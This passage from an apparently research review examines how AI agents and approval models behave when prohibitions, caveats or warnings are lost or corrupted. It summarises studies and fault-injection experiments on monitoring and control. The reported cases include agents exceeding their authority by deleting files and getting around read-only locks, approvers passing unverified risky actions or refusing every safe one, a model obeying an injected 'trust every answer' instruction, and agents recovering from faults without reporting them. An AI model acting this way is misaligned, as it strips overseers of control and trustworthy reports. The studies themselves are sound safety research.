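In 27% of failures, the instruction not to use a word made that word more likely than it had been with no instruction, probably because naming a word draws attention to it. But this also happened in 13% of successes, and Rana concluded that weak suppression accounts for most failures.

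*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) reports a practical case in which a ban seems to have backfired. The agent questions physics students without telling them whether they are right. Its developers first gave it a list of banned praise phrases, and the praise increased. They replaced the list with a few permitted openings and the principle that a reply to a correct answer must look the same as a reply to a wrong one. No praise then appeared in 16 replies designed to draw it, but the test was tiny, and the permitted openings may have contributed as much as the principle.

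If the same pattern holds for actions, a monitor's prohibition is weakest when it is most needed, such as when an agent with a nearly full disk and a folder of huge backups already has a strong reason to delete them. But Rana's curve should not be used to predict an agent's error rate, because a single word from a 7-billion-parameter model is very different from a tool call that a much larger model makes after several paragraphs of reasoning.

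### Robots and software agents that receive a prohibition

In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They fine-tuned the models on affirmative instructions only, such as "pick up the hamburger", and then gave them instructions with an exclusion, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the task and respected the exclusion. The simulated tests covered ten scenarios, in which the robot had to avoid a particular object, colour, size or destination, or several of these at once.

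| Model | Success on affirmative instructions | Success on negated instructions | Negated, after the new training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71% | 1% | 58% |
| π0 | 68% | 15% | 63% |
| π0.5 | 93% | 3% | 88% |

The first two columns of results come from models with affirmative training only. These models could clearly handle the objects, so poor motor skills cannot explain most of the failures.

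The results on a real robot arm were similar. The researchers ran π0.5 on five household tasks (sorting, laundry, storage, cooking and dining), with 50 trials of each negated instruction. It succeeded in 12.4% of these trials before the new training and 88.8% afterwards. In the cooking task, its successes rose from 0 to 48 out of 50. Its success rate on affirmative instructions stayed at about 91%.

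The method, NegaAlign, adds small trainable layers to the model and leaves the rest unchanged. During training, it pairs each negated instruction with an affirmative one that satisfies it. For example, it pairs "any food except the chips" with the instruction for the hamburger. The new layers learn to make the model represent the scene the same way for both. Training took 4.6 hours for π0.5 and required no new robot demonstrations. Retraining the model on demonstrations of negated tasks took 180 hours and worked about as well.

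The near-zero starting scores reflect task training that contained no prohibitions, so they may not apply to a general-purpose language model, which has read millions of prohibitions. The repair adapts a robot to a chosen list of exclusions, 13 in simulation and five on the real arm, so the high scores do not show that the robot would respect an exclusion outside that list.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested whether software agents obey a signal closer to a monitor's advisory, shown at the point of access to a system, that tells them to stay out, slow down or take care. Agents running on four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials with the intact "deny" signal. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, GPT-4o did in 75% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. No agent withdrew in the 176 trials with a milder signal, so the agents were responding to the signal's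 content and not merely to its presence.

These results come from older models, with only 20 trials for each signal. An agent may also understand a prohibition but decide that its task takes priority. The effect on the backups is the same, but training a model to process "not" would not fix this kind of failure.

### What happens if the "not" is deleted

No one appears to have published an experiment that removes "not" from an instruction to an agent and records what the agent does next. Zhou and colleagues injected faults into messages between agents, but none of those faults removed a "not". One test in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) does the opposite and negates a requirement that an agent has already met. It measures whether a model that only judges the agent's finished record notices the mismatch.

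The nearest case is a side experiment in the robot study. Li and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, rewrite each instruction as an affirmative command before π0.5 received it. This often worked. For example, "the drink that is not red" became "the green drink". But "place any food except the chips on the plate" became "place any food on the plate", a clear, grammatical instruction that permitted the chips and gave no sign that anything was missing. With the rewriter, π0.5 succeeded on 56% of negated instructions. The failures include both dropped exclusions and other errors, such as picking the wrong object.

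Tests of intact prohibitions give a rough lower limit on how often an agent will violate a damaged one. If an agent deletes the backups in 2% of runs despite a clear "Do not delete the backups until the migration has been verified", it will probably delete them at least that often when the "Do not" is missing. How much more often is unknown. It might obey every time, or it might stop because "delete the backups until the migration has been verified" is odd English.

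Which failure matters more depends on how often each occurs. Suppose a fault removes "not" from one advisory in 1,000, and the agent always obeys the result. Suppose the agent also fails to apply an intact "not" once in 50. Out of 100,000 advisories, the fault would cause 100 deletions and the model's own lapses 1,998. If a better model cut the lapses to ten, the fault would become the main danger. That model would still make the 100 deletions unless it also learned to question suspicious messages, and following instructions more faithfully may well make it more likely to obey reversed ones.

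A monitor can sometimes avoid "not" by stating what the agent should do. For example, no single missing word would turn "Keep the backups until the migration has been verified" into an order to delete them. Without "keep", it is no longer an instruction. The sentence also doesn't name the forbidden action, which may help if naming an action makes it more likely. A fault could still replace "keep" with "delete", and some prohibitions are awkward to state positively. To forbid one of 40 tools this way, the monitor would have to list the other 39.

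## Tests of a lost caveat and of no message at all

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave language models notes claiming that an action was authorised, and measured how much more often the models approved the action when the notes left out the words showing that nobody had checked the claim. Deleting this caveat is similar to deleting "not" from a warning, which no published test has done. The study also included requests with no note at all, so it is relevant to missing warnings too.

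### Four notes about the same request

Each language model in this study reads a request with a note attached and answers APPROVE or REFUSE. Hu calls the models monitors, but they send no warnings, and their role is closer to that of an approval gate.

Hu wrote 40 risky requests and 16 safe ones. The risky ones are acceptable only with real authorisation, such as pushing a fix to a live system outside the normal change window. The safe ones are routine, such as adding a new hire to the team's calendar. Every request appeared in four versions:

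- **No claim:** the request alone, with nothing about authorisation.
- **Caveat visible:** "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized".
- **Caveat lost:** "this action is authorized".
- **Verified:** "VERIFIED: this action is authorized".

A careful approver would refuse the risky requests in the first three versions. The table gives the approval rates for those 40 requests. For the nine open-weight models, the rate is the average probability the model assigned to APPROVE. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, which Hu reached through their providers' servers, it is the share of approvals among five sampled answers per request.

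| Approver | No claim | Caveat visible | Caveat lost | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
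| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No model became more cautious when the caveat was lost. Approval rates rose most among the models that had followed the caveat, with Qwen2.5-14B's rising from 9% to 98%. Without the caveat, all eleven models approved the bare claim about as often as a verified one (within six percentage points).

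The deleted words also name the planner as the source of the claim, so the change can't be attributed to the loss of "UNVERIFIED" alone. In a separate comparison of wordings, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky requests when the note described the claim only as "requester-reported", against 16% with "UNVERIFIED". For that model, at least, naming a source was much less effective than saying that nobody had checked the claim.

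Hu also used two existing test sets of harmful or unsafe requests. Adding an unsupported claim that a supervisor had authorised the action raised average approval from 16% to 30% on one set and from 53% to 74% on the other, so the effect isn't confined to requests that Hu wrote.

### What models do with no note

With no note, the eleven models approved between 4% and 92% of the same risky requests. Model size doesn't explain the spread. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rates were 67%, 47%, 4%, 30% and 75%, in order of size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

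*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) names two possible defaults for an agent. Under "Prohibitive Closure" the agent must wait for permission, and under "Permissive Closure" it may act unless somebody objects. The paper recommends choosing by situation, with the first default for sharing sensitive user information and the second for acts like walking or sitting. A designer who writes rules in formal logic can pick either default, but a language model's default comes from its training, and Hu's first column suggests that nobody can guess it without a test.

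The first two columns also show what happens when the whole note, both claim and caveat, fails to arrive. Four models (Qwen2.5-14B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) then approve more often, and the other seven approve less often. The largest rise is in Qwen2.5-14B, from 9% to 75%, and the largest fall is in Qwen2.5-3B, from 99% to 4%. If a company tested the smaller model, found omission harmless and then deployed the larger one, a lost note would increase approvals instead of reducing them.

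The results for those seven models offer little reassurance to someone who sends plain prohibitions. Hu's note contains both a claim that favours approval and a caveat against it, and omitting the note removes both. Qwen2.5-3B seems to respond to "authorized" and almost entirely ignore "UNVERIFIED", so for that model the note works as a permission. A prohibition such as "Do not delete the backups until the migration has been verified" contains no claim that favours approval, so losing it would presumably leave an agent at least as likely to delete the backups.

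### Ordinary software that loses the caveat

Hu then stopped deleting the caveat by hand and let other models handle the note. One model wrote a request marked "UNVERIFIED", Qwen2.5-1.5B summarised it, Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary for storage in memory, and an approver read the result. No component was told to hide anything.

| Approver | Risky requests approved, mark intact | Risky requests approved, after the chain | Safe requests refused, mark intact | Safe requests refused, after the chain |
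|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-7B starts from 4% here but from 50% in the earlier test, so the starting rates of the two tests are not interchangeable.

The last two columns show that this caution also blocked safe requests. With the mark intact, Qwen2.5-14B refused every safe request, including the one about the team calendar. On average, the three approvers accepted 32% of safe requests and 3% of risky ones when the mark was intact, a gap of 29 points. After the chain, they accepted 100% and 68%, a gap of 32 points. The mark made the approvers stricter about all requests but no better at telling risky ones from safe ones.

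Most of the outright loss seems to happen in memory. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, labelled samples of the intermediate text without being told which model had written it. By their labels, the unverified status was missing in 10% to 13% of summaries, but in 36% to 90% of memory notes, depending on the compressor. Llama-3.1-8B kept the status in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 90% of its memory notes, so the task mattered as much as the model. One note without the caveat read, "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization."

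The chain also changes a note's length and tone, so the missing caveat doesn't explain all of the rise in approval. Hu's attempts to restore the caveat give some idea of how much it explains.

### Repairs that work on some models

The simplest repair was to append an "UNVERIFIED, requester-reported" tag to the end of the note. Hu tried this on the 15 risky notes per approver that had lost their status. Approval fell from 85% to 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 73% to 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68% to 41% for Qwen2.5-14B. With the original mark, approval rates for the same requests were between 0% and 8%.

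In 11 of the 15 notes, the claim of authorisation had disappeared along with the caveat, so the tag had nothing to qualify. Average approval for those 11 was still roughly 55% to 80% before any tag was added, perhaps because a compressed note reads like a plain instruction. In the four notes that kept the claim, a tag right beside it lowered approval more than a tag at the end. Approval was 57% with the tag beside the claim and 99% with it at the end for Qwen2.5-7B, and 58% and 63% for Llama-3.1-8B, but four notes are only weak evidence of a pattern.

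More faithful summaries helped only modestly. When Hu replaced the summariser with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of notes that kept some wording about verification rose from 59% to 98%, but approval of risky requests fell by about ten points, to 48% for one approver and 43% for the other. The better summaries tended to state the authorisation first and put the caveat last, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." In a test without the memory step, Hu told the summarisers to preserve where a claim came from. The instruction removed the problem for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but only reduced it for the Qwen models.

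The third repair instructed the approver to count an authorisation only if somebody had verified it. With this instruction, losing the mark no longer changed Qwen2.5-14B's decisions, and the model still approved 99% of safe requests that carried a verified authorisation. Llama-3.1-8B approved only 2% of those requests, which made it useless as an approver. The instruction increased the effect of a lost mark on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

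Replacing the one-word mark with an explicit warning worked best, reducing approval of risky requests to zero on all three models that Hu tried. Hu ran that comparison only on risky requests, so it is unknown how many safe requests the models would refuse because of the warning. The summariser could also still drop a warning written in prose.

Each repair depends on how a particular model rewrites or interprets a sentence, and models differ in both. Hu recommends putting the status in a separate field that the approver reads directly, but did not build such a system. Hu also found that a field placed inside text that a summariser rewrites can disappear too.

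### From approving to acting

An approver in this study answers once and can do nothing else. An agent with tools could look up who authorised the request, or ask, which would tend to make it safer than these results suggest. But Hu's approvers also judged somebody else's proposal, whereas an agent that has spent an hour on a migration has its own task to finish, and that would tend to make it less safe.

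The open-weight approvers have at most 14 billion parameters and are well behind current models, but that is not a reason to dismiss the result, because the newest model in the set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the largest swing, from 6% to 99%. The study also weakens a permission instead of damaging a prohibition, so it tests how models handle missing qualifications in general and only indirectly how they handle warnings.

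Models that approve an agent's actions are now used in products as well as in experiments. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a model decides whether the agent's riskier actions may run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode since 14 August 2026, unless the user had already set a different default.

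### Agents that have no written prohibition

Several studies from 2026 give an acting agent the same task with and without text that limits what the agent may do. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this text is a paragraph headed "Scope of consent". A typical task asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and an old file holding the only copy of a system's passwords. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. The researchers ran 76 such tasks in Claude Code with approval prompts switched off, and counted the runs in which the agent exceeded its authority.

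| Model in Claude Code | With the consent paragraph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 16% |

Removing a limit made these agents less restrained, though in most runs they still stayed within it. The size of the effect is uncertain. When Qu and colleagues also varied the style of the request, the number of files and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17 points to 2.6. Their automatic judge also flagged somewhat too many runs. A person who re-examined 50 runs disagreed with about a quarter of its flags, all of them in one category of task.

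The surrounding software affected how often agents overstepped more than the missing paragraph did. On a larger set of 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 28% of runs in Claude Code but only 1% in OpenHands, an agent framework that stops to ask before continuing. *SNARE* (2026), which searches for tasks likely to provoke overstepping, found it in about one in five runs across four coding agents. Because the tasks were selected this way, that rate would overstate how often agents overstep in everyday use.

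*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) comes closest to testing a missing prohibition on current models. Lim and Neo cut 100 real coding sessions short and had a second model play the user and the computer from there on. The agent then needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. With no written rule about such files, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 each got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. When the project's instructions forbade changing read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around it, and Kimi K3 did in 13 sessions.

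An agent without the rule could reasonably have taken the lock for a faulty setting, as Lim and Neo point out, so the 90% rate doesn't measure knowing disobedience. That hardly matters for understanding what happens when a rule is missing. Two of the agents obeyed the rule in every session when they had it, but without it they would have gone ahead in roughly nine sessions out of ten. A tester who only gave them intact instructions would have no reason to expect this.

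The stop-and-slow-down notices in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* follow the same pattern. Most agents had obeyed the "deny" notice, but when the researchers suppressed all notices, agents completed the task in 98 of 100 runs. They were right to complete it, since it was a harmless check of disk space, but the result means that only the notice had stopped them before. Losing the mildest notice, "warn", would have changed little. Agents are supposed to acknowledge it and carry on, and in 100 runs none mentioned it to its operator.

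Weaker evidence comes from agents whose memory returned a cancelled policy as if it still applied. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* that agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when their instructions contained no rule against it, and in 12.9% when they contained one. The two groups of trials used different scenarios, and the researchers warn against treating them as a controlled comparison.

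### Newer models depend more on the caveat

A missing caveat can affect a model's behavior more if the model pays more attention to caveats. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on irreversible actions, such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched that name. The right response was to find out which one the user meant. The researchers varied how much the search tool revealed and compared 36 earlier agents with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

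| What the agent could see | Earlier agents that acted anyway (average) | Three newest models that acted anyway (range) |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One reservation, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One reservation, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
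| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The second row has a caveat and the first does not, so comparing them tests the loss of a caveat, this time with agents that take actions and some of the strongest models available. The earlier agents ignored the caveat, so losing it made no difference, and they meet the fail-safe condition only because they read badly. The newest models nearly always heeded the caveat and cancelled the visible reservation almost every time it was absent, so they fail the condition because they read well.

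The newest models make these errors because they lack information, not because they are careless. In the first row, the search result is identical to the one for a customer who really has one reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up differs between two situations, the agent must be equally likely to act in both before it asks a question. The same limit applies to the truncated message "Deletion of the backups is approved".

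The note also made the newest models hold back from safe cancellations. With the note present, they cancelled in under 15% of runs even when only one reservation existed.

### Telling an agent what silence means

If a model's default response to silence is unpredictable, a developer can try to specify one in its instructions. One of the agent instructions in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) covers requests for personal data. The agent must ask the person concerned, and if no reply comes, "their silence is a denial." This works because the agent has asked a question and knows to expect an answer, whereas it has no reason to expect a message from a monitor that writes only to object.

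Zhao and colleagues added a broader instruction, telling agents to do only what the user's words authorise. When the search reported a count of two, the earlier agents then acted 9% of the time, down from 54%. But the instruction also made most agents less likely to act on a single, unambiguous record, by more than 20 points. When nothing hinted at a second reservation, each agent still acted about as often with two reservations as with one, because it couldn't learn of the second from an instruction to be careful.

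Anthropic has built the cautious default into the model that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that whatever the agent chooses on its own initiative counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. In the company's own evaluation, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. Its stricter first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the actions that had gone too far but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

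In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approving model recognised the danger but mistook something in the conversation, such as an earlier approval of a similar step, for consent to the action. Agents can make this mistake too. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes one that took an ambiguous "continué" as approval to install a tool while a stand-down was in force. Under a default of "forbidden unless permitted", a model must still decide what counts as permission, and Hu's approvers were poor at that.

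Auto mode avoids one of the problems in Hu's chain by withholding text from the approving model. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools, so an agent's unsupported remark that an action is authorised never reaches it. The same filter would also remove a genuine warning in a tool's output. If the backup advisory came that way and the agent missed it, the approving model would have to stop the deletion without having received the advisory.

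## Experiments that damage messages between agents and tools

In fault injection, researchers damage one message in a chosen way and leave everything else unchanged, whereas Hu's chain of summarisers changed several things about each note at once. Researchers have done this in tens of thousands of runs, mostly with tool results and messages between agents. Agents often carry on as if a message were complete when a piece of it is missing, though something usually goes visibly wrong when an expected message doesn't arrive at all.

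### How an injector works

An injector is a program that intercepts a message between a sender and a receiver, applies a fault such as deleting a field or swapping a word, and passes on the result. The sender's and receiver's code stays the same. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built an injector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. It acts as the tool's server when communicating with the agent and as the agent when communicating with the server.

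Each damaged run needs a matched clean run, with the same task, model and arrangement of agents, because agents also fail when nothing is wrong. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested a two-agent system, Camel, that completed at most 37.8% of its online-shopping tasks without any faults. If they had blamed every failure in a damaged run on the damage, they would have counted many tasks that Camel couldn't do anyway. They therefore looked only at tasks that a system had completed without faults, and measured how many of those it still completed with them. Zhou and colleagues use the same idea to calculate a loss:

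> loss = damaged runs that fail although their clean run succeeded ÷ all damaged runs whose clean run succeeded

The clean run should also pass through the injector, with faults switched off, because the injector itself may slow or alter messages. Iannillo and colleagues ran every task without the injector, with an idle injector and with faults. The idle injector did not significantly change the scores, so they could attribute the later drop to the faults.

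A tester also has to confirm that the fault happened. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never reached their target because the run ended too early. Iannillo and colleagues switched faults on in 450 runs, but no fault occurred in 55 of them, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those 55 runs raises the measured drop in task score from 60% to 67%.

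Testing a monitor's advisory this way would produce two runs, one for each side of the fail-safe condition. One pair of runs would not be enough, because an agent's output varies from run to run. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination three times. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces the variation instead. Its software records every tool response in a clean run, then replays the run with one response changed and marks the step where the agent's behaviour diverges. The agent calls the real tools again only after that point.

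### Damage that raises no alarm

Zhou and colleagues carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks in shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. In each run, a worker agent gathered evidence and passed it to the agents that checked it and made a decision. The main experiment used three models and six faults. In one fault, a request never reached the worker. The other five affected the final handoff of evidence: some required content went missing, its meaning changed, an out-of-date message arrived instead, the message missed its deadline, or no message arrived.

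Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in task failure. The researchers called a failure silent if the agents carried on after the fault without rejecting the message or stopping. By that definition, 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete records were silent, but the rate varied enormously between faults:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Required content missing from the final handoff | 76.2% |
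| Meaning of the final handoff altered | 26.3% |
| Out-of-date message in place of the final handoff | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker never delivered | 2.3% |
| Final handoff past its deadline | 0% |
| Final handoff never delivered | 0% |

About a third of all failures lacked complete records, so the overall 20.7% is less certain than the sample size suggests. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for incomplete records to explain.

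In one run on a forum task, the worker sent its evidence to a verifier, and the injector removed three required fields from the message. The software could still parse it as a valid message, but under the rules of the experiment the verifier should have rejected it. The verifier accepted it, and the logs recorded no problem. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence that should have supported the answer was missing.

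So some of the 80.2% were right answers without proper support. Requiring that support is a stricter standard than most users would apply, but it is useful for warnings. An agent that never received the end of the backup advisory might still leave the backups alone, but only because it didn't need the disk space.

The 0% for a final handoff that never arrived does not apply to a monitor's advisory. The receiving agent was waiting for the evidence and could not continue without it, whereas an agent may not be expecting a warning. The 76.2% for missing content is more relevant because a truncated advisory can also remain readable, and prose has no required fields for a program to check.

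Truncation also did the most harm in tests with another injector, according to AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*. The injector damages the replies that an agent system gets from its own language model. It can cut a reply at 30% of its length, return an empty one, scramble its characters or replace it with a server error. The agents detected server errors and timeouts and tried again, but they passed truncated replies along as if they were complete. Later attempts to diagnose the fault identified truncation correctly only 4.3% of the time, and developers tended to blame the model's ability instead.

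Mazumder and Lia found the same divide in 120 scenarios with 12 kinds of fault. They tested five agents, built on four models, and scored whether each agent handled the fault honestly, for example by reporting an error instead of inventing a result. The agents passed 94% of runs with an explicit server error and 86% of runs with a timeout, but only 50% of runs in which a tool returned out-of-date information and 42% of runs in which it returned an empty result with no error. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as the latest number.

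The empty results are the closest of these to a missing warning. To pass, an agent had to treat an empty reply as a lack of information and not as a "no". Two agents passed only one scenario out of ten, while the best passed nine. The scenarios with out-of-date, contradictory, irrelevant and empty results were all written for this test, and Mazumder and Lia advise treating those findings as a hypothesis.

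The studies disagree about how often agents notice missing content. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually overlooked fluent but false evidence. In the runs by Zhou and colleagues, agents overlooked missing content far more often than altered content. The difference probably depends on whether the remaining text looks finished. The agents in the ICML paper were answering factual questions, and a search that returns nothing clearly leaves such a question unanswered, whereas a message missing three of its fields can still appear to contain an answer. An agent would therefore probably question a message cut off after "Do not delete the backups until" more often than one cut off after "Deletion of the backups is approved".

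### Why a second path helped more than a different model

Zhou and colleagues arranged their agents in three layouts. In the sequential layout, a planner instructs the worker, and the worker's evidence goes to a verifier and then to the agent that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor gives the worker its task, checks the evidence and makes the final decision itself. The flat layout is the same as the sequential one, except that the worker also sends a copy of its evidence straight to the final agent.

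With faults, the flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential layout 3.3% and the hierarchical layout 3.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from faults in the final handoff. When that message never arrived, the flat layout's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential layout's. When the fault came earlier, the flat layout's extra route had no intact message to carry, and the layouts were within 0.7 points of each other.

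Changing the model rescued far fewer failures than changing the layout. The researchers had results for every combination of model and layout in 1,408 damaged cases. Switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. In the other two layouts, losing the final handoff left the deciding agent with no evidence, which a different model could not fix.

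An agent can also recover without an extra route if it gets another chance to look. The website-administration tasks show this, because there the worker consults the site repeatedly. These are the success rates for one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, when a message never arrived:

| Layout | Request to the worker lost | Result of a lookup lost | Final handoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
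| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

The researchers traced 110 of the sequential and hierarchical runs in which a lookup result was lost. In 82 of them, the agents later received another table from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. By the time of the final handoff, the worker had stopped looking things up, so only runs in the flat layout could recover.

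The flat layout's advantage comes partly from the experiment's design. Its extra route carried a copy of the message from before the injector acted, so a fault in the final handoff did not affect that copy. In a follow-up experiment, the flat layout completed all 18 runs when the fault affected only the main route, and none of 18 when it affected every route. Real faults can easily affect every route at once. For example, if a monitor appends the backup advisory to two long logs, a length cap on all tool output could cut it from both.

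The extra route also did little to reduce silent failures, and mostly prevented failures that somebody would have noticed. In the runs with complete records, changing from the sequential to the flat layout reduced failures from 94.6% of runs to 32.1%, but silent failures only from 17.6% to 16.6%.

Jia and colleagues found a similar benefit from keeping a second copy when they removed essential information from messages inside two multi-agent systems. In Camel, two agents pass everything back and forth, and the system still completed about 67% of the tasks it could do without faults. MetaGPT, which writes software, keeps all messages in a shared pool that every agent can read, and it completed more than 90%. The two systems do different kinds of work, so some of that gap may come from the tasks. A simple monitor setup is more like the sequential layout, because the monitor sends its advisory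 once, by one route, to one agent.

### A mix of faults taken from bug reports

Zhou and colleagues scheduled each fault equally often, so their overall rates cannot tell a company how often its own agents would fail. Iannillo and colleagues tried to match the mix of faults to real incidents. They had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussion threads from public projects that provide tools over MCP. About three-quarters of the threads did not describe a failure. The remainder gave them proportions for six types of fault:

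| Fault | What the injector does | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with random values | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

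Over 90% of the faults in the mix are permanent and recur on every later call. People are more likely to report a persistent bug than one that vanishes on the second try, so the researchers describe their mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday conditions.

The agents worked on 25 tasks that required several tool calls, and a language model scored the results out of 10. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 with the injector idle to 3.23 when it injected faults. Unfinished runs counted as zero, but they account for little of the drop, because the score fell by 57% even among finished runs.

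Each task ran on the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The two scored similarly without faults, and the larger model did not keep a greater share of its score when faults occurred. It also finished slightly fewer of the runs with faults (91.1% against 95.6%), though the difference could be due to chance. The confidence intervals are wide enough that a larger model could still be moderately better or worse at handling faults. The researchers found some evidence that the surrounding framework matters more than model size. Scores fell less for agents built with LangChain than for those built with two other frameworks, but agents in one of those two also encountered several times as many faults.

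Agents often retried calls even after permanent faults, making small changes as though the problem were temporary. They kept going longer after plausible but wrong output than after explicit errors, because the wrong output was marked as a success. Runs with wrong output met 7.5 faults on average, compared with 4.2 for runs with explicit errors. The study's six fault types do not include truncation, so it has no data on the fault most like a cut-off advisory.

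### When the choice of model does matter

Two of the studies found large differences between models. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, GPT-4.1 recovered from a corrupted search result in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 71% to 78%. In *AgentCheck*, five agents scored between 77 and 105 out of 120. Two of them used the same Gemini model with different surrounding software, and both scored 96.

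These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. In the ICML study, the researchers falsified one search result and then let the tools work normally again, so a careful agent could repeat the search and discover the contradiction. Zhou and colleagues also found that the choice of model mattered when information was still available. In their flat layout, the loss from faults ranged from 36.8% to 61.6% depending on the model, but in the other two layouts it was about 97% for every model. A better model helps only if the agent can still get the missing information. *SSCBench* (2026) makes the related point about interpreting such tests that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one agent later saw evidence that contradicted the fault.

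AgentChaos gives more weight to how agents are arranged than its results support. It reports that four multi-agent systems ranked in the same order of robustness with each of four models. But on the coding test for which it lists all the results, only the last-place system was the same with every model. That system, MapCoder, has agents work one after another, and it lost 46 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The other three lost 15 to 24 points, and their order changed from model to model.

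In one experiment by Jia and colleagues, the stronger model coped far worse with a corrupted instruction. They used Table-Critic, in which one agent answers questions about a table and another judges the answers and asks for corrections. They inserted an instruction telling the judge to trust every answer without checking, then planted errors in the answers. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still completed 70.6% of the tasks it could do without faults. With GPT-5, which had performed better without faults, it completed 6.3%. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often disobeyed it and questioned suspicious answers.

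This experiment is the most similar of these to garbling an advisory, because the damaged text told an agent how to behave. It supports the worry that a model that follows instructions more faithfully will also follow reversed ones. However, the corrupted instruction was clear and complete, and a real fault would produce one like that only by chance. The experiment measured whether the models obeyed a wrong instruction, so it doesn't show whether they could recognise a damaged one. Both models are also well behind current ones, and newer models may be better at questioning an instruction that makes no sense in context.

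### Recovery that goes unmentioned

Agents often overcome a fault without reporting it. Across 3,175 damaged runs in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, agents reached the correct final answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs (about five in eight recoveries), they did so without acknowledging that some earlier evidence had been wrong.

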